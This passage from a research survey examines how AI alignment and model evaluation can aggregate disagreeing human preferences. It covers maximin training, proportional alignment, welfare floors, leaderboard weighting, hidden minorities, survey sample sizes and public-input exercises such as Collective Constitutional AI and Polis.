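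Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members can report strategically without coordinating, as long as they know the groups' sizes and which way the average points. Respondents to an ordinary opinion poll don't have this information and would have little reason to use it. Strategic reporting is more plausible when people know that their answers will train a widely used system.

Replacing the average with the median of each weight removes the incentive to misreport in this two-group setting, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship instead follows the preferences of one randomly chosen person. Under this rule, the 30 percent minority wins 30 percent of disputes and nobody gains by lying, although critics object that it leaves too much to chance.

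### Training for the worst-off group

An early remedy was to apply maximin to training. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) presented an impossibility result for serving diverse preferences with a single reward, and proposed an alternative. As *MPO* (2025) explains, this method uses a separate reward model for each set of preferences and trains the language model to raise whichever reward is lowest. Chakraborty and colleagues tested it in the 2024 paper on GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, language models that are now obsolete.

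Maximin training protects a minority whatever its size, but developers have to know which groups exist and collect enough comparisons from each. They also have to decide what counts as the lowest reward, because the Bradley-Terry formula contains only differences between rewards. Developers therefore can't use it to tell which group is worst off, just as they can't with scores whose levels aren't comparable. They can set each group's zero at, say, its average reward for the untrained model's responses. But maximin training then protects the group that has gained least from training, which may not be the group that the model serves worst.

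### Giving each group its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for proportionality without knowing who belongs to which group. They define a group as everyone with the same favourite response, and look for a rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity: if a response rises in people's rankings, the model doesn't give it less often.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one response to another, the model favours it.
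- Population-proportional alignment: the model gives each group's favourite at least some guaranteed fraction of the group's population share.
- Population-bounded manipulability: a group's size limits how often it can get its favourite by misreporting.

Random dictatorship satisfies all four, but requires knowing people's first choices, which comparisons don't always reveal. If half the population ranks a, b, c and the other half c, b, a, every pair is tied. Every pair is also tied if half rank b, a, c and half rank c, a, b, but then a is nobody's first choice.

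Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper limit on the share of people whose favourite each response could be. If only 40 percent of people prefer b to a, b can't be the favourite of more than 40 percent. A response's limit is its lowest share of the vote against any other response, and the model gives each response with probability proportional to its limit. In the example with 60 and 40 percent, the limits are 0.6 for a, 0.4 for b and 0 for c, so the model gives response a 60 percent of the time and response b 40 percent. In the two tied populations, every limit is 0.5 and each response appears a third of the time, including one that is nobody's favourite.

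Proportionality also reduces how often people get the response they prefer. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer response a and 40 percent prefer response b. If the model always gives response a, 60 percent of people get the response they prefer. If it gives each response in proportion to its support, 52 percent do (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Kim and colleagues prove that no rule satisfies both their proportionality axiom and the majority criterion, and they add a setting that shifts the model gradually from one to the other.

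The first test of the method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. In the next table, the win rate is how often people prefer the recommended film to a random one. The proportionality level is the lowest value, across films, of how often the model recommends a film divided by the share of people who rank it first.

| Method | Win rate | Proportionality level |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.778 | 0 |
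| Nash learning | 0.771 | 0 |
| Proportional method, most proportional setting | 0.599 | 0.487 |
| Proportional method, most majoritarian setting | 0.778 | 0 |

Even in its most proportional setting, the method recommended at least one film only about half as often as proportionality would require. But groups gained less by misreporting their preferences than they did under RLHF. In an intermediate setting, misreporting raised the probability of a group's favourite film being recommended by an average of 0.0009, compared with 0.061 under RLHF.

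The evidence for language models is weaker. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, on questions about favourite colours with 1,000 simulated people. The proportionality level was only 0.088, compared with 0 for direct preference optimisation, a common alternative to RLHF, and the win rate fell from 0.857 to 0.616. In a test on writing style, the level rose from 0.379 to 0.501 and the win rate fell only from 0.848 to 0.840, but GPT-4.1 both supplied the preferences and classified the responses. The proportionality axiom also depends only on people's first choices, so it does not guarantee anything for a compromise that everyone ranks second.

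### Working with a model's impact on people

Wojtowicz and colleagues instead show explicitly how a model affects each group. They describe each response by a list of features and assume that how much a person values a response is a weighted sum of these features. For each pair of responses, they multiply the difference in features by the model's probability of choosing the first response minus one half. They average the results over users' questions to get the model's impact vector. Multiplying this vector by a person's feature weights gives that person's welfare. A welfare of zero means that the model is no better for them than a random choice between the responses.

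The advantage is that welfare becomes a simple sum. A requirement such as "no group may be worse off than with random responses" is a linear constraint, and standard methods can find the model that has the highest mean welfare while meeting it.

Suppose users ask two questions equally often. On the first, everyone prefers the same response and values it at 1. On the second, 70 percent of people prefer one response and value it at 1, while 30 percent prefer the other and value it at 2.

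| Rule | How often the majority wins the disputed question | Majority's welfare | Minority's welfare | Mean with population weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 100% | 0.500 | −0.250 | 0.275 |
| Highest mean with a floor of 0 | 75% | 0.375 | 0 | 0.263 |
| Follow a random person on each question | 70% | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.260 |
| Maximin | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a floor, the majority always wins because 0.7 × 1 is more than 0.3 × 2. With a floor of 0, the minority no longer loses overall, and the mean falls by less than 5 percent. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to whoever would otherwise fall below it. Here the minority's weight rises from 0.30 to 0.35, which balances the two groups' interests in the disputed question.

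They also prove that ordinary RLHF has the same impact as following a randomly chosen labeller on each question, if users ask the same questions as in training. This result describes a model that keeps giving responses with the fitted probabilities. The Borda result, under which the majority would always win a choice between two responses, differs because it assumes that the developer maximises the reward without limit.

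Following a random person can cause large losses when a minority cares a lot and the majority hardly cares. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this loss has no limit in theory, but they found only limited losses in data on kidney allocation, food donations, the Moral Machine and responses from language models. In the language-model data, which covered 2,387 people, RLHF, the random-person rule and even the rule with the highest mean each left some people worse off than random responses would. Floors limited this harm but lowered the mean, mostly because the model could protect a small number of people only by making others much worse off.

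These results depend on the features capturing what people value, and on knowing which questions users will ask. They also require comparing how much different people care. The researchers inferred this from how consistently each person chose, so someone who answers carelessly is treated as caring little.

### Which results apply to scoring

Most of these methods are for training, where a developer has to decide how a model responds when people disagree. Someone who scores finished models and already has each population's alignment score doesn't need votes, which would discard how far one model leads another. In the running example with populations A to E, model Y beats X three votes to two if each population gets one vote, no matter how far X leads in A.

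Evaluators who have only comparisons, as on public leaderboards, do need a social choice rule, and the winner can depend on which models are included. Suppose the five populations vote with equal weight, a tie counts as half a win, and the evaluator ranks models by Borda score. The developer of X then adds versions of X that score just below it in every population.

| Models on the list | Borda score of X | Borda score of Y | Leader |
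|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z | 0.450 | 0.700 | Y |
| With one weaker version of X | 0.633 | 0.667 | Y |
| With two weaker versions of X | 0.725 | 0.650 | X |

X overtakes Y because X beats its own weaker versions in all five populations, while Y beats them in only three. Evaluators can prevent this by allowing only one version per developer or by publishing the head-to-head results, in which Y still beats X.

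The formula for the alignment score also determines whether proportional training looks like an improvement. Suppose 60 percent of a population choose answer A and 40 percent choose B, and a developer takes a model that always picks A and retrains it to pick A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. Santurkar and colleagues' method compares distributions of answers, so the model's score rises from 0.60 to 1. Wightman and colleagues' method uses only the most frequent answer, so the score stays the same. If the score is instead the probability that a randomly drawn answer from the model matches a randomly drawn person's, it falls from 0.60 to 0.52.

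## Finding the minorities that an average hides

When one group's score falls and all other scores stay the same, the mean with population weighting falls by

change in global score = group's share of the population × fall in its score

In the running example, population E contains 0.2 percent of the people, and model X scores 0.30 there. If X's score in E dropped to 0, the global score would fall by 0.002 × 0.30, or 0.0006. A rise from 0.900 to 0.901 in population A would offset that loss.

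A high mean can hide a minority with very low scores. X would also get its 0.838 if about 16 percent of people scored 0 and everyone else scored 1.

### Minorities inside an equally weighted group

Equal group weighting protects E, but not minorities within the listed groups. Suppose 30 million of A's 600 million people speak a minority language, and their score falls by 0.50. That lowers A's score by 0.025. The global score falls by 0.015 with population weighting and 0.005 with equal group weighting, because equal weighting reduces A's share of the weight from three fifths to one fifth. These 30 million people outnumber D and E combined, yet equal weighting gives them 1 percent of the total weight and D and E a combined 40 percent.

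The minimum misses them as well. A's score would be 0.875, far above E's 0.30, so the minimum would stay where it was.

### Simpson's paradox

An average can also point in the wrong direction. In Simpson's paradox, a comparison that holds in every group reverses when someone pools the groups. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a test of how well language models handle statistical pitfalls, uses the example of a drug that appears beneficial overall but harms patients in every age group. The same can happen when different people rate different models:

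| | English speakers | Swahili speakers | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Q | 0.80 (900 raters) | 0.50 (100 raters) | 0.77 |
| Model R | 0.85 (300 raters) | 0.55 (700 raters) | 0.64 |

Model R scores higher than Model Q with both language groups, but Q leads by 0.13 overall because nine in ten of Q's raters belong to the group that gives higher scores. Applying the same weights to both models fixes this, as it does for weighting by users. If each language gets half the weight, R leads 0.70 to 0.65. A model that scores higher in every group has the higher mean under any fixed set of weights.

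Even with fixed weights, gains in some groups can hide losses in others. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The pooled results showed no such harm, but separating the test questions by context revealed significant losses for disability, sexual orientation and physical appearance when the context was ambiguous. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, though it seems closer to ordinary dilution, since the losses appeared only in some contexts.

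### How many people a survey needs

To find a badly served group, a survey has to reach enough of its members. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and we want an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap between the group and everyone else at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the rest of the sample is large enough for its average to count as known, the number of group members needed is about

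n = (2.8 × standard deviation / gap)²

For a gap of 0.1, this gives 31.4, so the survey needs 32 members of the group. If the group makes up 2 percent of the population and the survey samples people proportionally, that means about 1,600 respondents, though nearly half of such surveys would still include fewer than 32 members by chance. Halving the gap to 0.05 quadruples the requirement to 126 members, or 6,300 respondents. For a group as small as E, even a gap of 0.1 requires 16,000 respondents.

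The World Values Survey aims for 1,200 people per country, a sample that would include about 24 members of a 2 percent minority. A survey of that size can describe a country reasonably well and still miss a large gap for one of its minorities.

### When 100 white Americans choose the model

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) show in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* how an average can rise while a minority becomes worse off. They asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to language models and rate their responses. The 21 models are now obsolete, but the experiment is still useful because it separates the people who choose a model from the people who have to use it.

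Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of 100 people from their US participants and picked the model that each panel had rated highest on average. Some panels were drawn from the whole US sample, and others only from white people, only from men or only from people aged 45 and over. They then checked how well each chosen model suited the whole US sample and various groups within it.

For the US sample as a whole, panels of 100 white Americans appeared to do better than representative panels. For any target average rating, the white panels were at least as likely to pick a model that reached it. But non-white participants were worse off. The share-times-gap formula shows how both can be true. If 70 percent of people gain 2 points and 30 percent lose 3, the average rises by 0.5 points. Someone judging the panels by average welfare would conclude that excluding non-white people was an improvement.

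Excluding people didn't always raise the average. Panels of 100 men did worse for the US sample as a whole than representative panels did. Small panels, even representative ones, also tended to choose worse models.

Kirk and colleagues caution that some differences could be noise, because their national samples were too small to be representative in ways they hadn't measured. They also can't tell whether white and non-white participants wanted different things from the same conversation or talked about different topics. People may use rating scales differently, but the results were similar when the researchers instead counted how often participants chose a model's response over the others shown. The UK sample gave similar results too.

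By that second measure, the best single model for the US was people's first choice only 45 percent of the time. Participants usually saw four responses, so picking at random would give 25 percent. A developer who offers everyone the same model can therefore expect most people to sometimes prefer a different one, even if the developer chose the model fairly.

### How rankings shift with age

A more recent study has enough people in each group to look for such differences directly. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK for the HUMAINE project. All three work for Prolific, a company that recruits research participants and so has an interest in showing that careful recruitment matters. Each participant sent the same messages to two anonymous models at once and then said which was better. The project compared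 28 models.

The researchers divided people by age, ethnicity and political affiliation into 22 groups, with 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons in each. They fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which each group's preferences can raise or lower an AI system's estimated strength. Finally, they weighted the groups by their census shares, a method called post-stratification.

A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, did better with older people.

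Part of the 2.8 is probably noise, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and could swap places. The contrast with ethnicity and politics is more convincing because all the groups had similar numbers of comparisons.

Census weights make the overall ranking more representative, but it is still an average. Suppose a model's strength is 0.3 higher among people under 35 and 0.3 lower among people over 55, and these groups make up 30 and 37 percent of adults. Weighted by group size, these differences add up to −0.02, so the model's overall score is almost the same as if every age group found it equally good.

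The analysis also estimates separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics and adds them up. If young Black conservatives want something that can't be predicted from what young people, Black people and conservatives each want, the analysis will miss it. The study covers only two countries, so it doesn't show whether age matters more than nationality or language.

### Whether five rankings can represent 116 languages

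In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed 89,193 votes, excluding ties, from Arena, a website where visitors compare the responses of two anonymous models. The votes covered 52 models and 116 languages. According to Moondra and colleagues, the single global ranking represents these voters badly, while a handful of rankings based on language and task would represent nearly all of them.

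Moondra and colleagues measure this by coverage. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the winner a high enough probability of winning, apparently at least 65 percent for the main result. The global ranking covers 21 percent of votes. A portfolio of several rankings covers a vote if at least one of them does, and five rankings together cover more than 96 percent. They conclude that the vast majority of users fall into one of five "preference clusters".

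That conclusion doesn't follow, because a portfolio can reach high coverage without containing any information about voters. For example, a portfolio could consist of an arbitrary, highly confident ranking of the 52 models and the same ranking in reverse. Every decisive vote would agree with one of the two, so coverage would be 100 percent. Five random, confident rankings would cover about 97 percent (1 − 0.5⁵), roughly what the five selected rankings achieve.

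The global ranking can have low coverage even if all voters have the same tastes. Suppose one model gives the better response 60 percent of the time. A correct ranking then gives that model a 60 percent chance of winning, so it covers none of the votes at a threshold of 65 percent. Such close contests are common on Arena because it tends to pair models of similar strength.

The figures for cancelled votes have a similar problem. The abstract reports that nearly two thirds of decisive votes cancel each other out, while the introduction gives 72.28 percent. They can't both be right under the paper's definition, which counts a vote as cancelled if another vote on the same two models went the other way. Neither figure shows that groups disagree. If voters split 64 to 36 on every pair of models, 72 percent of votes cancel, whether the split comes from two groups that disagree or from one population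 that is often unsure.

The paper also puts the best model's chance of beating the 50th-ranked model at no more than 53 percent. That figure comes from a 50-point gap on Arena's website. In the paper's own ranking, the gap is 268 points, which gives a chance of 66 or 82 percent, depending on which of the paper's two conversion formulas one uses.

### Why small language groups look consistent

The best evidence for hidden groups in the Arena data is that single-language rankings fit much better than the global ranking. Moondra and colleagues report that separating votes by language widens the gap between the best and worst models' scores by two orders of magnitude. They take this as a sign that people who share a language largely agree.

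But they tested each group's ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, and some groups had as few as 50 votes for 52 models. With so little data, the Bradley-Terry model's predictions become far too extreme. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives the example of a player who has beaten an opponent in all five of their games. The best fit gives that player a 100 percent chance of winning the next game, which implies an infinite gap in strength between the two.

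The same problem is much worse in a small language group. Suppose 50 voters each see a random pair of the 52 models and choose by coin toss. Few of the votes will contradict each other, since hardly any pair comes up twice, so a ranking fitted to them can typically "predict" more than 40 of the 50 with near certainty. The reported spreads look like this kind of error. The global ranking spans 277 points, and a spread a hundred times as wide would mean the top model practically never loses to the bottom one.

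The votes aren't independent either. LMArena (2025), the organisation behind the website, reports that about 30 percent of the votes in this dataset are follow-ups within a session and that one session contained 118 votes. One visitor could therefore cast more than the 50 votes a language needs to get its own ranking.

Individual results can be just as fragile. xAI's Grok-4 ranks third overall but last among speakers of Afro-Asiatic languages such as Arabic and Hausa. It came out on July 9, 2025, and the data end on July 25, so it may have had very few votes in those languages.

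These results don't show that speakers of different languages want the same thing. Random groups of votes had much smaller spreads than language groups, which would support a real difference between languages if the random groups had as few votes as the language groups. But the global ranking covered languages with few votes about as well as languages with many, so there is little sign that it neglects small languages in particular.

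A fair test would fit each language's ranking on some sessions and use it to predict votes in others. Glickman recommends testing on held-out data in this way, and also correcting the estimates by adding imaginary games. If each side gets one imaginary win, a player who has won five games out of five has an estimated 86 percent chance of winning the next one, instead of 100 percent.

### Portfolios of models

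The idea of a portfolio is worth keeping even if the evidence for these five rankings is weak. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* also argues that a single quality score can mislead when some users value caution and others creativity. A developer could offer several models and let people choose, or route each user to a suitable one. Moondra and colleagues calculate that six well-chosen models would cover about twice as many votes as the top six in the global ranking. But they inferred each voter's opinion of the other models from the same small-sample rankings, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

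A portfolio can also leave a minority out. In the running example, suppose a population counts as covered if at least one model in the portfolio scores 0.80 or more there. Model X covers A and B, and model Y covers C and D. Together they cover 99.8 percent of all people, but not the members of E, where the higher of the two scores is 0.40. A developer who wants to protect E has to set a coverage target for each population instead of one for everybody combined.

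### An audit for hidden minorities

The first of five steps for finding hidden minorities is to break down the scores by group. The groupings should include those that have already revealed gaps, such as country, religion, income and education in the European data. Combinations of groups matter too, but the number of people in them shrinks quickly. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical dataset of 5,000 patients, of whom 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and only 6 are Hispanic women over 80. Evaluators often drop such small groups or merge them into "other", which hides them. Fixing the list of groups in advance helps, because testing 22 equally well served groups at the 5 percent level produces about one false alarm on average.

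The next step is to oversample small groups, which makes their scores much more precise with little loss of precision in the global score. If an evaluator surveys 1,600 people and includes 100 members of a 2 percent minority instead of the 32 expected in a proportional sample, the margin of error for the minority's score shrinks from about 0.07 to 0.04. The evaluator then gives the minority its true 2 percent weight in the global score, which is about as precise as one from a proportional sample of 1,550 people.

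Some groups will still be too small, and for these the evaluator can use partial pooling, which combines a group's own average with information from other people:

pooled score = (n × group's average + k × overall average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of group members in the sample, and k is the variance of scores within groups divided by the variance between groups. With standard deviations of 0.2 within groups and 0.05 between them, k is 16. If the overall average is 0.70 and a group's six sampled members average 0.40, the group's pooled score is 0.62. With 100 sampled members and the same averages, it would be 0.44.

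Herlihy and colleagues use a more refined version that borrows data from related groups. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80, for example, also draws on other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. In their tests on medical and speech-recognition data, this was considerably more accurate than averaging each group separately, especially for groups with fewer than 25 members.

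Political scientists do something similar to estimate opinion in small regions. As *Bounding MrP* (2026) explains, they fit a model that predicts the answers of each type of person in a region, such as women over 65 without a degree. They then average these predictions, weighting each type by its share of the region's population in the census. This requires knowing how many people of each type live in the region, which they can't get from a census that publishes age and education only separately.

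Pooling can hide a minority a second time. If the true score for the group of six is 0.40, the formula will still report about 0.62 on average, because it treats most of the gap as noise. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw average and the number of people next to the pooled score. A low average error across groups also doesn't guarantee a good estimate for each one. *SureMap* (2024), which estimates many group scores at once, uses the mean absolute error across groups partly because it is less sensitive to outliers, but here the outlier may be the group we are trying to find.

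Fourth, the evaluator reports the worst-served group's score together with its uncertainty. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that the chance errors that pull down the lowest score also inflate common measures of the gaps between groups. In one of the paper's simulations, a system is right 80 percent of the time for each of 100 groups, with 50 people tested per group. By chance alone, we would expect the lowest group to score about 65 percent and the highest about 93 percent.

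Lum and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average sampling variance of the groups' scores from the variance observed between groups. In the simulation, this leaves roughly zero, which is the correct value. Margins of error are usually calculated by repeatedly resampling the data, which adds more noise and requires a second correction. In this simulation, intervals meant to contain the true variance 95 percent of the time never contained it without the second correction, and contained it 99.7 percent of the time with it.

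A margin of error for each group doesn't measure how sure we can be about which group is worst served. *The Leaderboard Lottery* examines the same problem in identifying the best model. On data modelled on a public leaderboard, the reported winner was truly the best model at most 58 percent of the time. The proposed remedy is to publish a set of plausible winners, and an evaluator could likewise publish a set of groups that might be the worst served. Interviewing new members of those groups would then give estimates without the bias that comes from selecting groups for their low scores.

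The last step is to leave out one group at a time and recalculate the global score. Rankings can depend on remarkably little data. Huang, Shen and colleagues, in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, found that removing 0.003 percent of the votes, or three in 100,000, can change which model comes first. In the running example, the test gives these results:

| Population left out | Population weighting, X and Y | Equal group weighting, X and Y | Winner under the minimum |
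|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.838 and 0.709 | 0.620 and 0.680 | Z |
| A | 0.744 and 0.723 | 0.550 and 0.675 | Z |
| B | 0.854 and 0.713 | 0.575 and 0.675 | Z |
| C | 0.858 and 0.701 | 0.625 and 0.650 | Z |
| D | 0.844 and 0.708 | 0.650 and 0.650 | Z |
| E | 0.839 and 0.710 | 0.700 and 0.750 | Y |

X wins under population weighting whichever population is removed. Y's lead under equal group weighting depends on including D, and Z's lead under the minimum depends on including E. Population weighting gives the most robust result by the usual standard, but partly because E hardly counts. An evaluator who runs this test should also look at the scores of groups whose removal barely moves the global score, such as E, which scores 0.30.

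## Comparing models and reporting results when the weights are disputed

People who disagree about the weights can still agree on which of two models is better if every weighting they consider reasonable puts the same model ahead. An evaluator can check this with simple arithmetic before anyone tries to settle the dispute.

### When one model wins under every weighting

One model dominates a second if it scores at least as high in every population and higher in at least one. The second model then can't have a higher weighted mean under any weights, or a higher minimum. If the first model scores lower in even one population, it doesn't dominate, and giving that population all the weight puts the second model ahead.

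No model in the running example dominates another. X scores higher than Y in A and B but lower in C, D and E. Z scores lower than Y in four populations but higher in E.

Sampling error makes dominance hard to demonstrate when there are many populations. Suppose a new version of a model truly raises the score by 0.01 in each of 66 countries, and the chance error in each measured change has a standard deviation of 0.01. Each country then has a 16 percent chance of showing a decline, and the chance that no country shows one is about 1 in 90,000. A more useful test is whether any country's decline is larger than chance would explain.

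### Finding the weights at which the order changes

Without dominance, an evaluator can work out how far the weights may move before two models swap places. Y scores 0.10 higher than Z in A and B, 0.20 higher in C and D, and 0.20 lower in E. The weights least favourable to Y put everything outside E on A and B, where Y's lead is smallest. If E has weight w, then

Y's lead over Z = 0.10 × (1 − w) − 0.20 × w = 0.10 − 0.30w

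This is positive when w is less than one third, so Y has a higher mean than Z whenever E gets less than a third of the total weight. The other limits follow in the same way.

| Models | The first always has the higher mean if | The second always has the higher mean if |
|---|---|---|
| Y and Z | E has less than 1/3 of the weight | E has more than 1/2 of the weight |
| X and Y | A and B together have more than 3/4 | A and B together have less than 1/3 |
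| X and Z | A and B have more than 1.5 times the weight of D and E | A and B have less than 1/3 of the weight of D and E |

Between these limits, the order depends on the individual weights. Population weighting gives A and B 90 percent of the total, which ranks X above Y, and X would still lead if their share were 80 or 95 percent. Equal group weighting gives A and B 40 percent, which is between the limits, and Y leads by 0.06.

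Amartya Sen made this kind of reasoning precise in 1970. His example was Nero, who supposedly enjoyed himself while Rome burned. We can conclude that the fire reduced the Romans' total welfare if the total falls at every reasonable exchange rate between Nero's pleasure and other people's suffering, even if we can't agree on an exact rate. The result is a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. If people consider every possible weighting reasonable, they can rank one option above another only when it dominates the other. The more they narrow the range of weightings, the more pairs they can rank, until a single weighting ranks them all.

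Suppose people agree only that the exponent τ on population size should be between 0 and 1. X and Y both rank above Z, but they can't be ranked against each other because their order changes at a τ of about 0.23. A developer who has to release one model can follow Sen's later advice and choose any option that no other option beats, which here means X or Y.

The verdict against Z holds only for people who accept averaging the scores, since Z has the highest minimum score. If a ranking had to hold under both the mean and the minimum, all three models would be left unranked. An evaluator could also avoid an unwelcome verdict by allowing an implausibly wide range of weights, so the range needs a justification too.

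### Rules for a chatbot from 1,002 Americans

Some developers have asked the public what their models should do, though not directly how to weight populations. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran one of the first such exercises. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the sample of 1,002 US adults, which matched the population by age, gender, income and geography. The survey company couldn't balance the sample by race, and the researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

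Participants wrote rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's rules on Polis, an online platform for public discussion. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 rules, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable ones. Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes. The researchers then ranked the rules by multiplying the two groups' approval rates, and kept the top ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing list of principles. The cut-off was 0.723, roughly the score of a rule that 85 percent of each group approve of.

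Each participant could vote, but the researchers chose the country, the measure, the cut-off and the final wording. Huang and colleagues list these as subjective decisions.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. On the opinion questions collected by Santurkar and colleagues, the model trained on the public's principles matched every political group 2 to 3 percentage points less well. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give opinions more often. The model trained on Anthropic's principles therefore has the higher alignment score whatever weights the political groups get, although Americans wrote the other model's principles. People may want a chatbot that doesn't share their opinions, so a higher score may not reflect what the public wants.

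### How Polis weights its opinion groups

Multiplying groups' approval rates ranks statements in the same order as a power mean with p = 0 and equal group weights, so a group's size has no effect. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which documents the measure, explains that one small group united in opposition can keep a statement from scoring highly even if all other groups support it unanimously. The measure is meant to prevent a tyranny of the majority.

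*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which participants are split into two groups of 70 and 30 percent. Two statements each get approval from 60 percent of all participants.

| Statement | Approval in the larger group | Approval in the smaller group | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal support | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Support concentrated in the smaller group | 43% | 100% | 0.43 | 0.43 |

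The product ranks the second statement higher, although most of the larger group don't approve of it. The minimum, which a platform called Remesh uses, ranks the first higher. Both measures ignore group size, but they define common ground differently.

The result also depends on how the software divides people. Suppose one statement has 90 percent approval in the first group and 70 percent in the second, while another has 75 and 85 percent. The products of their approval rates are 0.630 and 0.638, so the second statement ranks higher. If the software splits the first group into two halves with the same approval rates, the products become 0.567 and 0.478, and the first statement ranks higher. The split doubles the first group's weight, just as dividing population A into provinces increased A's weight.

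Blair and colleagues therefore average over many divisions of the participants instead of relying on one. Each statement divides participants into those who approve of it and those who don't, and the researchers check how well another statement does on both sides, then average the results over all the divisions. This was considerably more robust to missing votes than the Polis method. But because the average is over statements, a topic with fifty statements has far more influence than one with two, so someone still has to decide how to handle near-duplicates.

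### OpenAI's survey and its successors

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 sensitive prompts. About a third lived in the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's people, and all of them had to read English.

OpenAI asked an AI model to rank the same responses that participants had voted on, using the Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80 percent of the time. Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements with the ranking into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some and rejected or postponed others, so the votes didn't decide anything directly. The project concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements among them for later work,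 which avoided most of the weighting problem because it arises only when people disagree.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, who also work at OpenAI, published an explicit formula. The same participants had rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10 and could add their own. A response earns points for each criterion it satisfies:

points = average rating × (number of people who rated the criterion)^(1/4)

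The fourth root works like τ = 0.25, but applies to the number of raters instead of the number of inhabitants. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average is worth 10 points, the same as a criterion that one person writes and rates 10 and that nobody else sees. This protects unusual concerns, but it also gives a lot of influence to anyone who writes their own criteria and rates them highly.

In a follow-up with 982 people, raters preferred the response with the higher score a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Hitzig and colleagues say there is no single correct way to combine preferences, and suggest reporting results under alternative weightings or for subgroups.

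Other recent exercises have included many more people. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of its work in 2025, reports six online dialogues with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries. It mentions stratified sampling and "bridging-based" aggregation but gives no country weights. In late 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans and weighted the answers to be nationally representative. A sample of that size would include about 104 members of a group as small as E, enough to detect a large gap. Anthropic plans to extend the survey to other countries and will have to decide how much weight to give each one.

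A new approach is to let AI agents negotiate on people's behalf. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran 5,947 discussions in which agents representing simulated people divided a budget among four priorities. Although each agent sent one message per round, agents had more influence on the budget if they were told to write longer messages or be less cooperative, or if they spoke later. Agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those that ran on any of the four other models.

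In a separate experiment with 746 people, participants preferred being represented by an agent over giving their views to a single AI model, though most would rather have taken part themselves. The simulated discussions show that an equal number of messages doesn't guarantee equal weight, so anyone who uses such agents should measure each one's influence.

### A vote on the weights needs weights

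Letting the public choose the weights leads to the regress that Baum described for deciding who counts. Suppose the populations in the running example choose between population weighting, under which X wins, and equal group weighting, under which Y wins. A and B are better served by X, so they vote for population weighting, while C, D and E are better served by Y and vote for equal group weighting. Population weighting wins with 90 percent if every person has one vote, but equal group weighting wins by three to two if every population has one vote, so the winner is whichever weighting was used to count the votes.

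Requiring a weighting to win a vote counted with its own weights therefore doesn't settle which weighting to use. Letting organisations vote instead of people doesn't help either. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models an AI system as a social choice rule whose voters are stakeholder groups, such as educational authorities, but someone would still have to decide which groups qualify and how much each one counts.

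The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Huang and colleagues cite, argues that alignment requires finding principles that people widely consider fair, rather than the true moral theory. People may accept such principles even when they disagree with them, provided the process for choosing them gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. This is a good reason to fix the weights before anyone knows which model they favour. It doesn't settle whether each person or each population should get one vote, because defenders of either option can explain why it isn't arbitrary.

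Averaging the proposals can make the regress converge. Let m be the share of the final weighting that comes from equal group weighting, with the rest from population weighting. A and B propose m = 0, and C, D and E propose m = 1. The average proposal is 0.10 if we weight the proposals by population and 0.60 if each population counts once. People will now disagree about which average to use, but they can average again, giving the second average a share of either 0.10 or 0.60, which produces 0.15 or 0.40. Each repetition halves the gap, and both values approach 0.20. At m = 0.20, X scores 0.79 and Y scores 0.70.

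Everyone would have to accept a fixed list of populations and the use of averaging instead of majority voting. But this requires less agreement than settling on the weights.

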